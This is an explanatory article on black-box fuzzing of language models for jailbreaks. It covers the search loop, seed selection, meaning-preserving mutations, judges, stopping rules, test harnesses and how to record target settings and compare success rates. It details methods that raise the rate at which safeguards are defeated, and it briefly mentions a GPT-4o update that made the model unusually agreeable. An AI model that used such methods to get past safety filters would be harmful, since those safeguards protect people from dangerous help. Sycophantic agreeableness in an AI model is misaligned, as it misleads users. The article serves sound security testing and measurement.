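# Black-box fuzzing of large language models and how to benchmark it

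## What it means to fuzz a deployed language model

Black-box fuzzing tests a language model's safeguards by searching for prompts that get the model to give help its developer meant it to withhold. A program sends the model a long series of automatically varied prompts, scores the replies, and uses the scores to decide what to send next. Security researchers took the method from software testing, where it dates from about 1990. Some of its assumptions do not hold for language models, and this causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the results.

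### Deployed models and their safeguards

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. It computes how likely each possible next word is given the words so far, adds one, and repeats. Most people use such a model through a chat application, while software developers use an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The user's text, called the prompt, goes to the provider's computers, and a reply comes back. A test targets the whole system behind the API, not only the model. The provider chooses the model's version and settings, often adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), and may run other programs that screen the traffic.

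Safeguards are the parts of the target meant to stop it from giving dangerous help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of them. Developers train the model itself on human ratings of its replies, so that it learns to refuse certain requests. They also use adversarial training, which means constructing attacks and training the model to handle them. Outside the model, filters inspect prompts and replies, and monitors watch for signs of misuse across a user's activity. A filter may still stop a prompt that gets past the model's training. Safeguards also seem to matter more than general ability for resisting attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker showed data from an attack competition in which more capable models resisted somewhat better, but attributed the large gains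 to targeted investment by companies, for instance in separate classifiers around the model.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should have stopped. Testers call the underlying request the goal, to distinguish it from the wording of the input. Some jailbreaks work for a single goal, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. Each study sets its own threshold for "most".

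Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a system keeps behaving safely when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Average behaviour is a poor guide to it, because an attacker needs only one phrasing that works. A model might give a harmful reply to one ordinary prompt in a million and still give one nearly every time to some odd phrasing. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known attack techniques, eleven of which entered the results. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the rewritten ones.

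The results behind that average varied widely between models. The three smaller models got worse by about 21 percentage points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues do not take this drop as proof of robustness, because the larger models may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. Scoring errors could also explain the drop.

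### Fuzzing in ordinary software

The word "fuzz" goes back to Barton Miller and colleagues, who used it in 1990 for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. A typical modern fuzzer starts from a valid input, called a seed, such as an image file. It changes a few bytes, opens the result in the program under test, watches what happens, and repeats this very many times. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the file that crashed it. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, that Google continuously fuzzes more than 1,200 open-source projects.

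*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han et al., 2018) defines fuzzing more exactly as running a program on inputs drawn from a space that extends beyond the inputs the program expects. The sampling need not be random, and not every input has to be malformed, as long as some are inputs the developer may not have planned for. A campaign is one run of a fuzzer against one program with one security policy, and a "bug oracle" is whatever determines that an execution has violated the policy. For early fuzzers, the policy was that the program must not crash.

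Fuzzers differ in how much information they use about the program they test. A black-box fuzzer observes only the program's inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the code to work out which inputs would make it follow a given path. Grey-box fuzzers fall between the two, and many of them collect a lightweight trace of which parts of the code have run and keep any input that reaches a new part. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) attributes the weakness of black-box fuzzing to its lack of information about the program's structure, because random changes are extremely unlikely to satisfy a narrow condition that guards a piece of code. If a branch opens only when a four-byte field holds one exact value, a random guess at the field succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. Manès and colleagues acknowledge that the three categories overlap in practice, since a black-box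 fuzzer may collect some information about its runs and a white-box fuzzer often approximates.

### Why outsiders work from the outside

A language model's weights, the learned numbers that turn a prompt into a reply, are the closest thing it has to source code. A tester who has them can calculate how a small change in the prompt shifts the chance of a particular answer. Outsiders don't have the weights of the leading commercial models. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and APIs, to open-weight models that anyone can download. A tester using a chat application or an API gets little more than text back.

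Researchers therefore applied black-box fuzzing to language models. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) modelled their tool on AFL, a well-known software fuzzer, and classed it as black-box because they used neither the code nor the weights of the models they tested. A test can be black-box even when the tester could have access to a model's internals. For example, the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark were all open-weight, but Maple and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not see the weights, the system prompt or the details of any filter.

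The one advantage of this position is that ordinary attackers share it, so a paying customer could also find any weakness that a fuzzer finds through the public API. But attackers aren't limited to querying the API. Bengio and colleagues point out that malicious users may study an open-weight model to identify weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Fuzzing a deployed model also poses problems that software testers seldom face. The tester cannot tell from a refusal which safeguard produced it. The provider can change the model or its filters partway through a campaign without telling anyone. A fuzzer also sends the kind of traffic that misuse monitors are designed to catch, so the provider may suspend the account before the test is over.

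### A crash needs no judge

The two kinds of fuzzing differ mainly in how a tester recognises failure. When a program crashes, the operating system reports it, so nobody needs to read anything to know. Software fuzzers can also look for subtler faults, still by applying a fixed rule to a recorded event. Schloegel and colleagues mention sanitizers, which expose errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, and differential testing, which compares how different programs treat the same input.

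A model replies in prose, so a fuzzer needs a judge to decide whether the reply is harmful. The model may open with a refusal and then comply, agree eagerly but supply nothing useful, or give wrong instructions. The judge can be a person, a simple rule or another language model, and it can make mistakes. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had to give their fuzzer an oracle, a set of rules for telling successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Maple and colleagues found that the language models they used as judges tended to mark safe replies as unsafe. Such errors inflate the count of harmful replies and misdirect the search, because the fuzzer returns to whatever the judge has rewarded and may end up specialising in prompts that fool the judge.

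Any text is a legitimate prompt, so there is no clear line between expected and unexpected input, and the tester has to choose what counts as failure by writing a policy that the model might violate. This policy need not be about help with dangerous tasks. For example, *RoleFUZZER* (2026) uses fuzzing to test whether a model keeps to the role its instructions assign.

The second complication is that the same prompt can get different replies. The service usually picks each word at random according to probabilities the model has computed, so a prompt that is refused once may get full compliance a minute later, even if nothing has changed. Software fuzzing also involves randomness, in the choice of mutations (the rules that alter an input) and in the machine's environment, but a developer who receives a crashing file can usually reproduce the crash by opening it. A jailbreak works only with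 some probability. If that probability is 5%, twenty independent tries have a 64% chance of at least one success, and a single failed attempt to reproduce the jailbreak does not refute the finding.

### Four kinds of claim

A finished campaign produces a log of prompts, replies and verdicts. People use such logs to support four claims: that a weakness exists, that it occurs at a certain rate, that it takes a certain amount of effort to find, or that a search with a given budget did not find it. Each claim needs different evidence, so a log that is ample for one may be nearly useless for another.

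The easiest claim to establish is that a weakness exists. One prompt is enough, provided the tester has kept the exact reply, recorded the target's version and settings, and obtained a verdict that a careful reader would agree with. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of adversarial testing an "existence proof" and do not require it to produce a number.

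Finding a weakness leaves open how serious it is, and that judgment can have large consequences. In 2026 Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. According to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*, the US Commerce Department responded with export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. Anthropic described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The department and Anthropic could agree that the jailbreak existed and still disagree about what response it warranted. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a grading scheme for such cases. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scheme rates a jailbreak by the capability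 an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

A tester who reports a success rate has to say which goals it covers, how they were chosen, how many attempts each goal received, and how often the judge is wrong. A fuzzer's raw log is a poor source for this rate because the fuzzer keeps reusing prompts that have already worked, and the share of successes in the log mostly reflects that reuse. A tester can avoid this problem by fixing the set of prompts the fuzzer found and trying them on new goals. Even then, the rate may cover only a narrow set of attacks. When Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back with an updated classifier, it claimed, according to CybersecAsia, that the classifier blocks the specific exploit in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one exploit and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles the altered versions a fuzzer would go on to produce.

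Claims about cost need a record of everything the search consumed, including failed attempts, and a description of who or what did the searching. In the FAR.AI report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models with combinations of known jailbreak techniques. Their method was not a fuzzer, because it did not adapt to the target's replies, but the same reasoning about cost applies. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains of misuse. Among 1,000 random combinations, they found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at roughly $58 and $278 each. Among 500 combinations put together by experts, they found 385 and 231. The share that were universal for Grok 4.5 rose from about 6% to 77% with no change in the model, so the cost of finding a jailbreak depends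 on both the model and the search method.

The same tests found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that none was found below an estimated cost of $14,000. Such a result carries weight only if the tester reports how much was tried and shows that the search can find jailbreaks where they exist. The results on Grok and Gemini show that this search can find them. Timm and colleagues say that finding none "does not guarantee security".

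The results for an older model, GPT-5.5, show why the warning is needed. Their search found no universal jailbreak in that model either, but CybersecAsia reports that the UK government's AI institute had identified one within hours. Both results can be right. The institute may have searched differently or defined "universal" differently, and OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the two tests.

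### Ninety per cent and forty per cent

Most published comparisons rest on success rates, which rarely measure the same thing. *JailbreakBench*, an early attempt at a common standard, said that existing work computed costs and success rates "in incomparable ways". Maple and colleagues still had much the same complaint in October 2026.

An invented example shows how hard it can be to compare success rates. One paper reports that its fuzzer succeeds on 90% of goals, and another reports 40%. The first paper tested an older open-weight model with no filters. Some of its goals were mild enough that the model might have answered them if asked directly, its judge counted any reply that did not open with a refusal as a success, and the fuzzer had 50 attempts at each goal. The second paper tested a current commercial service that filters both inputs and outputs. Its goals all concerned weapons, its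 judges were specialists who required usable detail, and the fuzzer had one attempt at each goal.

The number of attempts alone could account for the gap. If every attempt by the first fuzzer had an independent 4.5% chance of success, 50 attempts would produce at least one success on 90% of goals. The second fuzzer would then be almost nine times as successful per attempt. A reader also cannot work out what the second fuzzer would have scored with 50 attempts. It would score nearly 100% if each goal had an independent 40% chance on every attempt, but still 40% if the same 40% of goals always succeeded and the rest never did. The two percentages alone are therefore not enough to determine which fuzzer is stronger or which model is easier to break.

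## How a black-box fuzzer for language models works

GPTFuzzer, which Yu and colleagues released in 2023, set the pattern for later fuzzers of language models. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is a revised version published at the USENIX Security conference. The tool searches for templates, which are texts with an empty slot where the fuzzer inserts a goal to make a complete prompt. The same template can be used with many goals, and one that works on most of them comes close to a universal jailbreak.

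### The loop

In general terms, a campaign runs like this:

```
pool = initial seeds
until a stopping rule applies:
    seed      = choose a seed from the pool
    candidate = mutate(seed)
    for each goal under test:
        reply   = query the target with candidate + goal
        verdict = judge(goal, reply)
        log the prompt, the reply and the verdict
    reward = share of verdicts that are successes
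    if reward > 0:
        add candidate to the pool
    update the record of seed with reward
```

The reward is the fraction of goals for which a candidate draws a harmful reply, so a candidate that succeeds on 18 of 20 goals has a reward of 0.9. With a single goal, the reward is either 1 or 0. Successful candidates return to the pool, where later mutations can build on earlier ones, and this makes the process a search rather than a series of separate trials.

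Unlike a grey-box software fuzzer, which can build on any input that reaches new code, a language-model fuzzer usually keeps a candidate only if at least one attempt succeeded. Until an attempt succeeds, the pool does not grow and the fuzzer has no basis for choosing one seed over another.

### Initial seeds

GPTFuzzer started from 77 human-written templates posted online. To measure how much this starting pool matters, Yu and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, on the 46 goals for which none of the 77 templates had worked. They allowed 500 queries per goal. Starting from all 77 templates, the fuzzer solved 43 goals, at an average of about 178 queries. Starting from only the five best, it solved all 46, at an average of about 22. But finding the five best had taken 7,700 queries to the same model, or 167 for each of the 46 goals, which cancels the saving.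 Even templates that had failed on every goal were somewhat useful as seeds, since their mutants solved 21 of the 46.

Published templates become less effective once developers train their models against them. *JBFuzz* (Gohil, 2025) gives the example of an old template that worked on a version of GPT-3.5 but failed on the newer GPT-4o. JBFuzz therefore starts with new templates that a language model has written around themes known to have worked before. *Papillon* (2024) starts with an empty pool. It tries up to ten queries per goal using templates written from scratch, adds the successful templates to the pool, and then runs the ordinary loop on the remaining goals.

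### Choosing the next seed

A fuzzer can use each query on only one seed. Choosing that seed is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. The gambler can learn a machine's rate only by playing it, but every coin put into a poor machine could have gone into the best one. In fuzzing, the seeds are the machines, and the payout is the reward that a seed's mutants earn.

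Two simple rules for choosing seeds don't use the results of earlier queries. Random choice gives every seed the same chance, while round robin goes through the pool in order and then starts again. Under both rules, a seed that has never worked gets about as many queries as the best one.

The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, takes past results into account. It picks the seed with the highest score, where

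score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the seed's average reward so far, N is the number of iterations the fuzzer has completed, n is the number of times it has picked this seed, and c is a constant that the tester sets. The first term favours seeds that have done well. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the fuzzer tries the seed more often.

Suppose a fuzzer has completed 100 iterations with three seeds:

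| Seed | Times picked | Average reward | Bonus before multiplying by c | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| B | 8 | 0.30 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| C | 32 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

If c is 1, the fuzzer picks B next, although A has twice B's average, because eight trials are weak evidence about B. If B's average stayed at 0.30, the fuzzer would pick it eleven times in a row before going back to A. If c is 0.2, the fuzzer picks A next. When every seed's average is zero, the rule picks the seed with the fewest trials, which amounts to round robin.

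The pool forms a tree, in which each successful mutant is a child of the seed that produced it. UCB ignores this structure and treats the pool as a flat list. Yu and colleagues found that UCB mostly selected seeds from a few branches, so they replaced it with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree by following the branches with the best record. The search starts at the root, whose children are the initial seeds. It moves to the child with the highest score, calculated much as in UCB, and repeats this until it reaches a seed with no children.

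Ordinary tree search would always mutate the seed at the end of this path. Yu and colleagues let the walk stop early at each step with a small probability, so that older seeds higher in the tree are also mutated. They also reduced the reward for successes deep in the tree, to keep the fuzzer from following one family of seeds for too long. In the 2024 version, they set the stopping probability at 0.1 and subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each node on the path, with a minimum reward of 0.2. A full success at the end of a five-node path gives a reward of 0.5. On a nine-node path, the subtraction would leave 0.1, so the reward is 0.2.

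The evidence is mixed on which rule is best. In GPTFuzzer's own test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template found by tree search worked on 60 of 100 goals, compared with 55 for UCB, 37 for random choice and 29 for round robin. Using past results clearly helped, but with only one reported figure per rule, a gap of five goals is too small to show that tree search is better than UCB.

Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025), working at Amazon Web Services, dropped the tree search in *TURBOFUZZLLM*. Their fuzzer picks a seed at random with a probability that starts at 1 and falls to 0.2, and otherwise favours seeds that have worked well before. It also learns which mutations work best on each family of seeds. When they put the tree search back, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 98% to 72%.

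The choice of rule hardly affected the final success rate on an easier target. Gohil tried five rules on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and JBFuzz solved all 100 goals with four of them, including random choice. Those four took between 435 and 624 iterations, but luck could account for the spread because JBFuzz draws a goal at random each time. Drawing from 100 goals until each has come up at least once takes about 519 draws on average, with a standard deviation of about 126. The share of iterations that succeeded is a better way to compare the rules, and it was 67% for random choice and between 82% and 90% for the other three.

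### Mutations that keep the meaning

Software fuzzers change bytes at random. Doing this to a prompt would turn it into gibberish, and a useless reply to gibberish reveals little about the target's safeguards. Gibberish is also easy to catch with filters that block any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability. In *Papillon*, the successful prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average perplexity of about 35, below the average threshold of about 59.

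A mutation must also leave the goal intact. If an edit removes the slot or softens the request, the target may comply with a harmless request, and a judge that doesn't check the response against the original goal will record a success.

Fuzzers usually meet both requirements by having another language model do the rewriting. GPTFuzzer used ChatGPT to write a new template in the style of an old one, to blend two templates, or to lengthen, shorten or rephrase one. Since the model samples words at random, the same operation on the same seed gives a different result each time. Having several operations also helped. When Yu and colleagues allowed only blending, the strongest single operation, the best template worked on 47 of 100 goals, compared with 60 with all five.

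Goel and colleagues added five more mutations. One takes the series of changes that produced a successful template and applies it to a different seed. Without the five additions, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 98% to 54%. The mutations in *Papillon* depend on the goal, so the fuzzer writes each template to suit a particular request.

A language model is a slow mutator, however. Gohil measured 0.84 mutations per second for one, compared with 389 for the simple program JBFuzz uses, which replaces some of the words with synonyms of the same part of speech. The faster mutator shortens a whole campaign by a much smaller factor, because the fuzzer spends most of its time waiting for the target. One JBFuzz campaign against GPT-3.5 Turbo took about 1.5 seconds per iteration, and a language-model mutator would have added about 1.2 seconds.

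TemplateFuzz, the 2026 tool from Shen and colleagues, mutates the "chat template", the markup around the user's words that shows a chat model who is speaking and where each message begins and ends. Chat templates are unrelated to the jailbreak templates described above. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can edit this markup, but customers of a commercial API usually cannot. Bad markup can make a model incoherent, so TemplateFuzz gives each candidate a score that combines attack success with accuracy on ordinary exam questions. Across twelve open-weight models, accuracy fell by an average of 1.1%.

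### Judging, keeping and stopping

The fuzzer needs a verdict on each reply before it can continue, so the judge has to be fast and cheap as well as accurate. Yu and colleagues labelled 7,700 replies by hand and used most of them to train RoBERTa, a small language model, as a classifier. It judged 1,540 held-out replies in 37 seconds with 96% accuracy, while GPT-4 took almost an hour and a half and reached 92%. Gohil's JBFuzz converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then classifies the list with a small neural network. This is about 16 times faster than using a judge based on GPT-4o.

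Shen and colleagues returned to the method that needs the least computation, a list of telltale words and phrases. They compared its results with those of a model judge, checked the disagreements by hand and revised the list until the two agreed more than 90% of the time. The revised list classified 520 replies in under a second with 88% accuracy, while the model judge took 1,425 seconds to reach 89%.

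The classifiers in GPTFuzzer and JBFuzz save time partly by processing only the reply, so they can detect harmful text but not whether it answers the goal. *Papillon* therefore adds a second stage. RoBERTa screens every reply, and GPT-3.5 Turbo then rates the flagged ones from 1 to 10, taking the goal into account. Only a rating of 8 or more counts as a success.

Tools also differ in what they do after a success. GPTFuzzer adds a candidate to the pool if it worked on at least one goal. TemplateFuzz keeps only candidates with an above-average success rate and little loss of accuracy, and it regularly removes those that have stopped improving. JBFuzz saves the successful mutant in its results and gives the parent seed more weight, but the published algorithm does not return the mutant to the pool, so mutations never accumulate and JBFuzz keeps sampling variations of the original seeds.

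Stopping rules strongly affect the result. When GPTFuzzer attacks a single goal, it stops at the first success or after 500 queries. When it attacks 100 goals together, it uses all 50,000 of its allotted queries and tries each new template on every goal, which wastes queries if most templates fail. Goel and colleagues gave their fuzzer 4,000 queries for 200 goals, enough to try only 20 templates on the full set. To try more, they dropped each goal once the fuzzer had solved it and abandoned a template after failures on a tenth of the goals. Abandoning weak templates early was their most important change. Without it, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 98% to 31%. This rule can discard useful templates, since one that works on 5% of the goals would fail on all of the first 20 about a third of the time. However, the fuzzer can return to an abandoned template later and try it unchanged on the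 goals it skipped.

JBFuzz stops after 1,000 iterations, after three hours, or once it has solved every goal. A time limit makes the result depend on how fast the provider answers, so a slow service could look more robust than it is. Gohil extended the limit to twelve hours for DeepSeek-R1 because its API was slow.

### Five test designs

The table shows how the developers of each fuzzer tested it. HarmBench and AdvBench are public collections of harmful requests.

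| Fuzzer | Main targets | Goals | Queries per goal | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer, Yu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 500, pooled | Trained RoBERTa | 87–96%, five best templates |
| *Papillon*, *Papillon* | Seven, including GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro | Subset of AdvBench | 100 | RoBERTa, then GPT-3.5 Turbo; GPT-4 for evaluation | 58–100% |
| TurboFuzzLLM, Goel and colleagues | Six, including GPT-4o | 200 from HarmBench | 20, pooled | Trained Llama 2 13B | 98–100% |
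| JBFuzz, Gohil | Nine, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 10, pooled | Small neural network | 99% on average |
| TemplateFuzz, Shen and colleagues | Twelve open-weight models | 520 from AdvBench | 100, pooled | Refined word list | 98.2% on average, five best templates |

"Pooled" means that all the goals share one budget. The range for GPTFuzzer covers four different starting pools.

The fuzzers can't be ranked by the last column because their budgets differ by a factor of 50 and each uses a different judge. They also count success differently. GPTFuzzer and TemplateFuzz count a goal as solved if one of the five best templates works on it, while the other three count any success during the campaign. TemplateFuzz's 98.2% also depends on editing the chat template. Shen and colleagues couldn't do this on five commercial models, so they placed the altered markup inside ordinary prompts.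 On those models, the five best templates solved 90% of goals on average, and the single best solved 63%.

GPTFuzzer's success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat varies widely with the test design. Yu and colleagues report rates of 87% or higher for their five best templates. Gohil reports 90% for the 2024 version, with an average of about 345 queries per goal. In *Papillon*, with 100 queries per goal, GPTFuzzer reached 38%.

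With 100 queries per goal, Shen and colleagues found that GPTFuzzer solved 72% of goals when they all shared one campaign, but only 30% when each goal had its own. In a shared campaign, a template discovered on one goal can solve others, and partial success across many goals gives the fuzzer useful feedback, whereas a fuzzer working on one hard goal may get only failures.

Even the ranking of two fuzzers can change within one study. On this model, Shen and colleagues found that GPTFuzzer scored 72.1% and TurboFuzzLLM 65.5% when they counted the five best templates, but 41.7% and 58.7% when they counted only the best one. When they ran a separate campaign of up to 100 queries for each goal, GPTFuzzer solved 15 of 50 goals and TurboFuzzLLM solved 33.

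The gap also depends on how many queries the fuzzers are allowed. On GPT-4o, Goel and colleagues found that TurboFuzzLLM beat GPTFuzzer by 98% to 28% with 4,000 queries, and by 100% to 69% with 20,000. In all these comparisons, the people running GPTFuzzer were presenting a rival tool, and some changed parts of GPTFuzzer. Goel and colleagues used Mistral Large 2 as the mutator for both fuzzers, while Shen and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with DeepSeek-Chat.

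The targets are also old. Llama-2 dates from July 2023, the version of GPT-4 in *Papillon* from June 2023, the version of GPT-4o in JBFuzz from August 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of them, and none of the five studies includes Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks in 2026. Newer models are not always more resistant, though. In Gohil's tests, Llama-2 resisted attacks better than the other eight models, most of which were newer.

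Developers can also use a fuzzer's output to strengthen a model, after which the attack success rate measured earlier no longer applies. Goel and colleagues retrained Gemma 7B, a small Google model, on 1,171 successful attack prompts paired with safe replies. In a new campaign, the success rate fell from 100% to 26%, and the average number of queries per success rose from 7 to 76. They did not report whether the retrained model also refused more harmless requests.

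### Test harnesses

A fuzzer is a search method, while a test harness is software that runs many kinds of tests and records the results. Two well-known open-source harnesses are NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT.

Garak works like a vulnerability scanner. The tester names a target model and selects probes, each of which supplies prompts aimed at one kind of weakness, such as jailbreaks or leaks of private data. A generator handles the connection to the target, and detectors check the replies for signs of failure. Garak logs the prompts, replies and verdicts, and reports how often the target passed each probe. Many of the probes send fixed prompts, though some adapt to the target's replies.

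PyRIT is a harness that provides parts that the tester combines into an attack, which may run over several turns of conversation. The parts are connections to targets, converters that alter prompts, scorers that evaluate replies, and a database that stores the exchanges. PyRIT also includes a fuzzer, a version of GPTFuzzer's loop.

Both harnesses standardise the connections between the parts of a test, so a tester can run the same probe on two models without rewriting it, or change the judge without changing the attack. The harnesses leave most of the test design to the user, including the goals, the number of attempts, the target's system prompt and settings, and the score that counts as a failure. Two teams can therefore use the same harness on the same model and report very different failure rates. If both keep full logs, either team can apply its own judge to the replies the other team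 logged and see how much of the difference comes from the scoring.

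## Specifying the target and the test goals

A success rate applies to one target and one set of goals, and nobody can reproduce it if the tester records neither in detail. Both are hard to specify because a provider can change the system behind a model's name and a request that sounds harmful may have a harmless answer.

### What to record about the target

A model's name tells a service where to send a request. As Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out, it does not determine what answers. The provider assembles that system from weights, system prompts, filters, settings, software and hardware, and can change any of them while keeping the name. A tester should therefore record everything that is visible or adjustable from outside:

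| What to record | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Model version and test dates | Developers retrain models against known attacks, so two versions with similar names may refuse different prompts |
| System prompt | Standing instructions can rule out a topic, or set up a role in which the model answers more freely |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | These control how much replies vary, and so how often a rare harmful reply turns up |
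| Maximum reply length | A low limit can cut off a reply before the harmful part |
| Reasoning level | More reasoning before the answer can help a model recognise a disguised request, but also help it carry out a complicated one |
| Tools | A model that can search the web or run code may supply details that it lacks on its own |
| Input and output filters | A filter can block a prompt before the model receives it, or a reply after the model has written it |
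| Access route | A provider's API, its chat application and another company's servers may use different versions, system prompts and filters |

The access route can affect test results. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compared what nine model providers and seven hosting companies disclose about their services. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same OpenAI model may look more robust on Azure. Seven of the nine providers run both an API and a chatbot, and none of them disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. A success rate measured through the API may therefore not hold for the chatbot.

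Researchers disagree about whether a tester needs to report the target's temperature. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next word, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable words more often. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) attacked five open-weight models and found that raising the target's temperature from 0 to 1 changed success rates by up to 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. They concluded that reporting the temperature was unnecessary because the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. But 18 points is a large error when the goal is to measure the success rate itself, although part of the difference may be noise, since they describe their evaluation set as only ten prompts.

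Temperature also matters more when a fuzzer makes many attempts at each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests from Llama 2 13B Chat under a range of settings. The average chance that a single reply was harmful stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many requests went from almost no chance of a harmful reply to a small one, and 49 attempts were often enough to get at least one.

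Some services don't let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports this of GPT-5, and *M-GATE* (2026) reports that some other models impose a default whenever reasoning is switched on. In these cases, the tester can only record that the provider controlled the temperature.

### Changes behind the same name

Many model names are aliases that providers redirect to newer versions. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" had pointed to ten documented releases in nineteen months. An alias can also hide a short-lived change. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

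Testers can try to keep the target fixed by using a dated snapshot, which the provider promises not to change. All nine providers in *Silent Updates* offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to check that the system answering a request was the one described in the provider's safety report.

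A dated name may not fix the rest of the system either. OpenAI's older API returns a label with each reply, called a system fingerprint, that the company says identifies the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these labels between March and May 2026, always sending the same prompt with the same settings from the same account. They tested six model names, four of them dated snapshots, and each returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints. No single fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's replies.

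The models may not have behaved in 223 different ways, since OpenAI has not published exactly what the label covers and many of the changes may have had little effect on the replies. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in the output instead. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) and recorded the probabilities each returned for the first word of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year, but none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of those 19 was a GPT-4o snapshot that later returned 129 fingerprints in the other study.

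The count of 37 is probably conservative, since Chauvin and colleagues flagged a shift only if it was at least twelve standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation. They could not confirm the causes. Two of the providers they contacted did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those that declined said it made changes regularly.

Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. Even when a model's weights are public, a hosting company can change the software, hardware or numerical precision it uses to run them. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, monitored one open-weight model, Kimi K2, at several hosts. In November 2025 the copy run by its developer, Moonshot, was completely stable, while nearly every check of the copy at DeepInfra detected a change.

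### Different replies at fixed settings

A temperature of 0 removes the deliberate randomness from a model's replies, but they can still vary. A busy service processes many customers' requests together, and the batch size slightly affects the arithmetic. If two words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then builds on a different word. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these effects are significant for words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

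*GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large open-weight model and got 80 different replies. After the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 replies were identical. Customers of a commercial API cannot make that change. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two Anthropic models, at temperature 0. The replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku and 58.5% of the time for Sonnet.

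These figures overstate the problem for safety tests, because two differently worded refusals are the same verdict. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often the verdict changed. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, using four temperatures and five random seeds, and a judge classified each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one verdict across the 20 runs. At temperature 0 alone, the figure was 5–12%, though inconsistent judging caused some of those changes. All four models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters), and larger commercial models may be more or less consistent.

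The overall success rate can stay fairly steady even when individual verdicts change, because opposite changes cancel out. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes the JailbreakBench results, reports that randomness in some models queried through an outside service moved success rates by at most 1–3%. A single unlucky reply affects an average over hundreds of goals less than it affects a claim that a particular prompt works, so a tester making that claim needs to repeat the prompt.

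### Reference targets and control prompts

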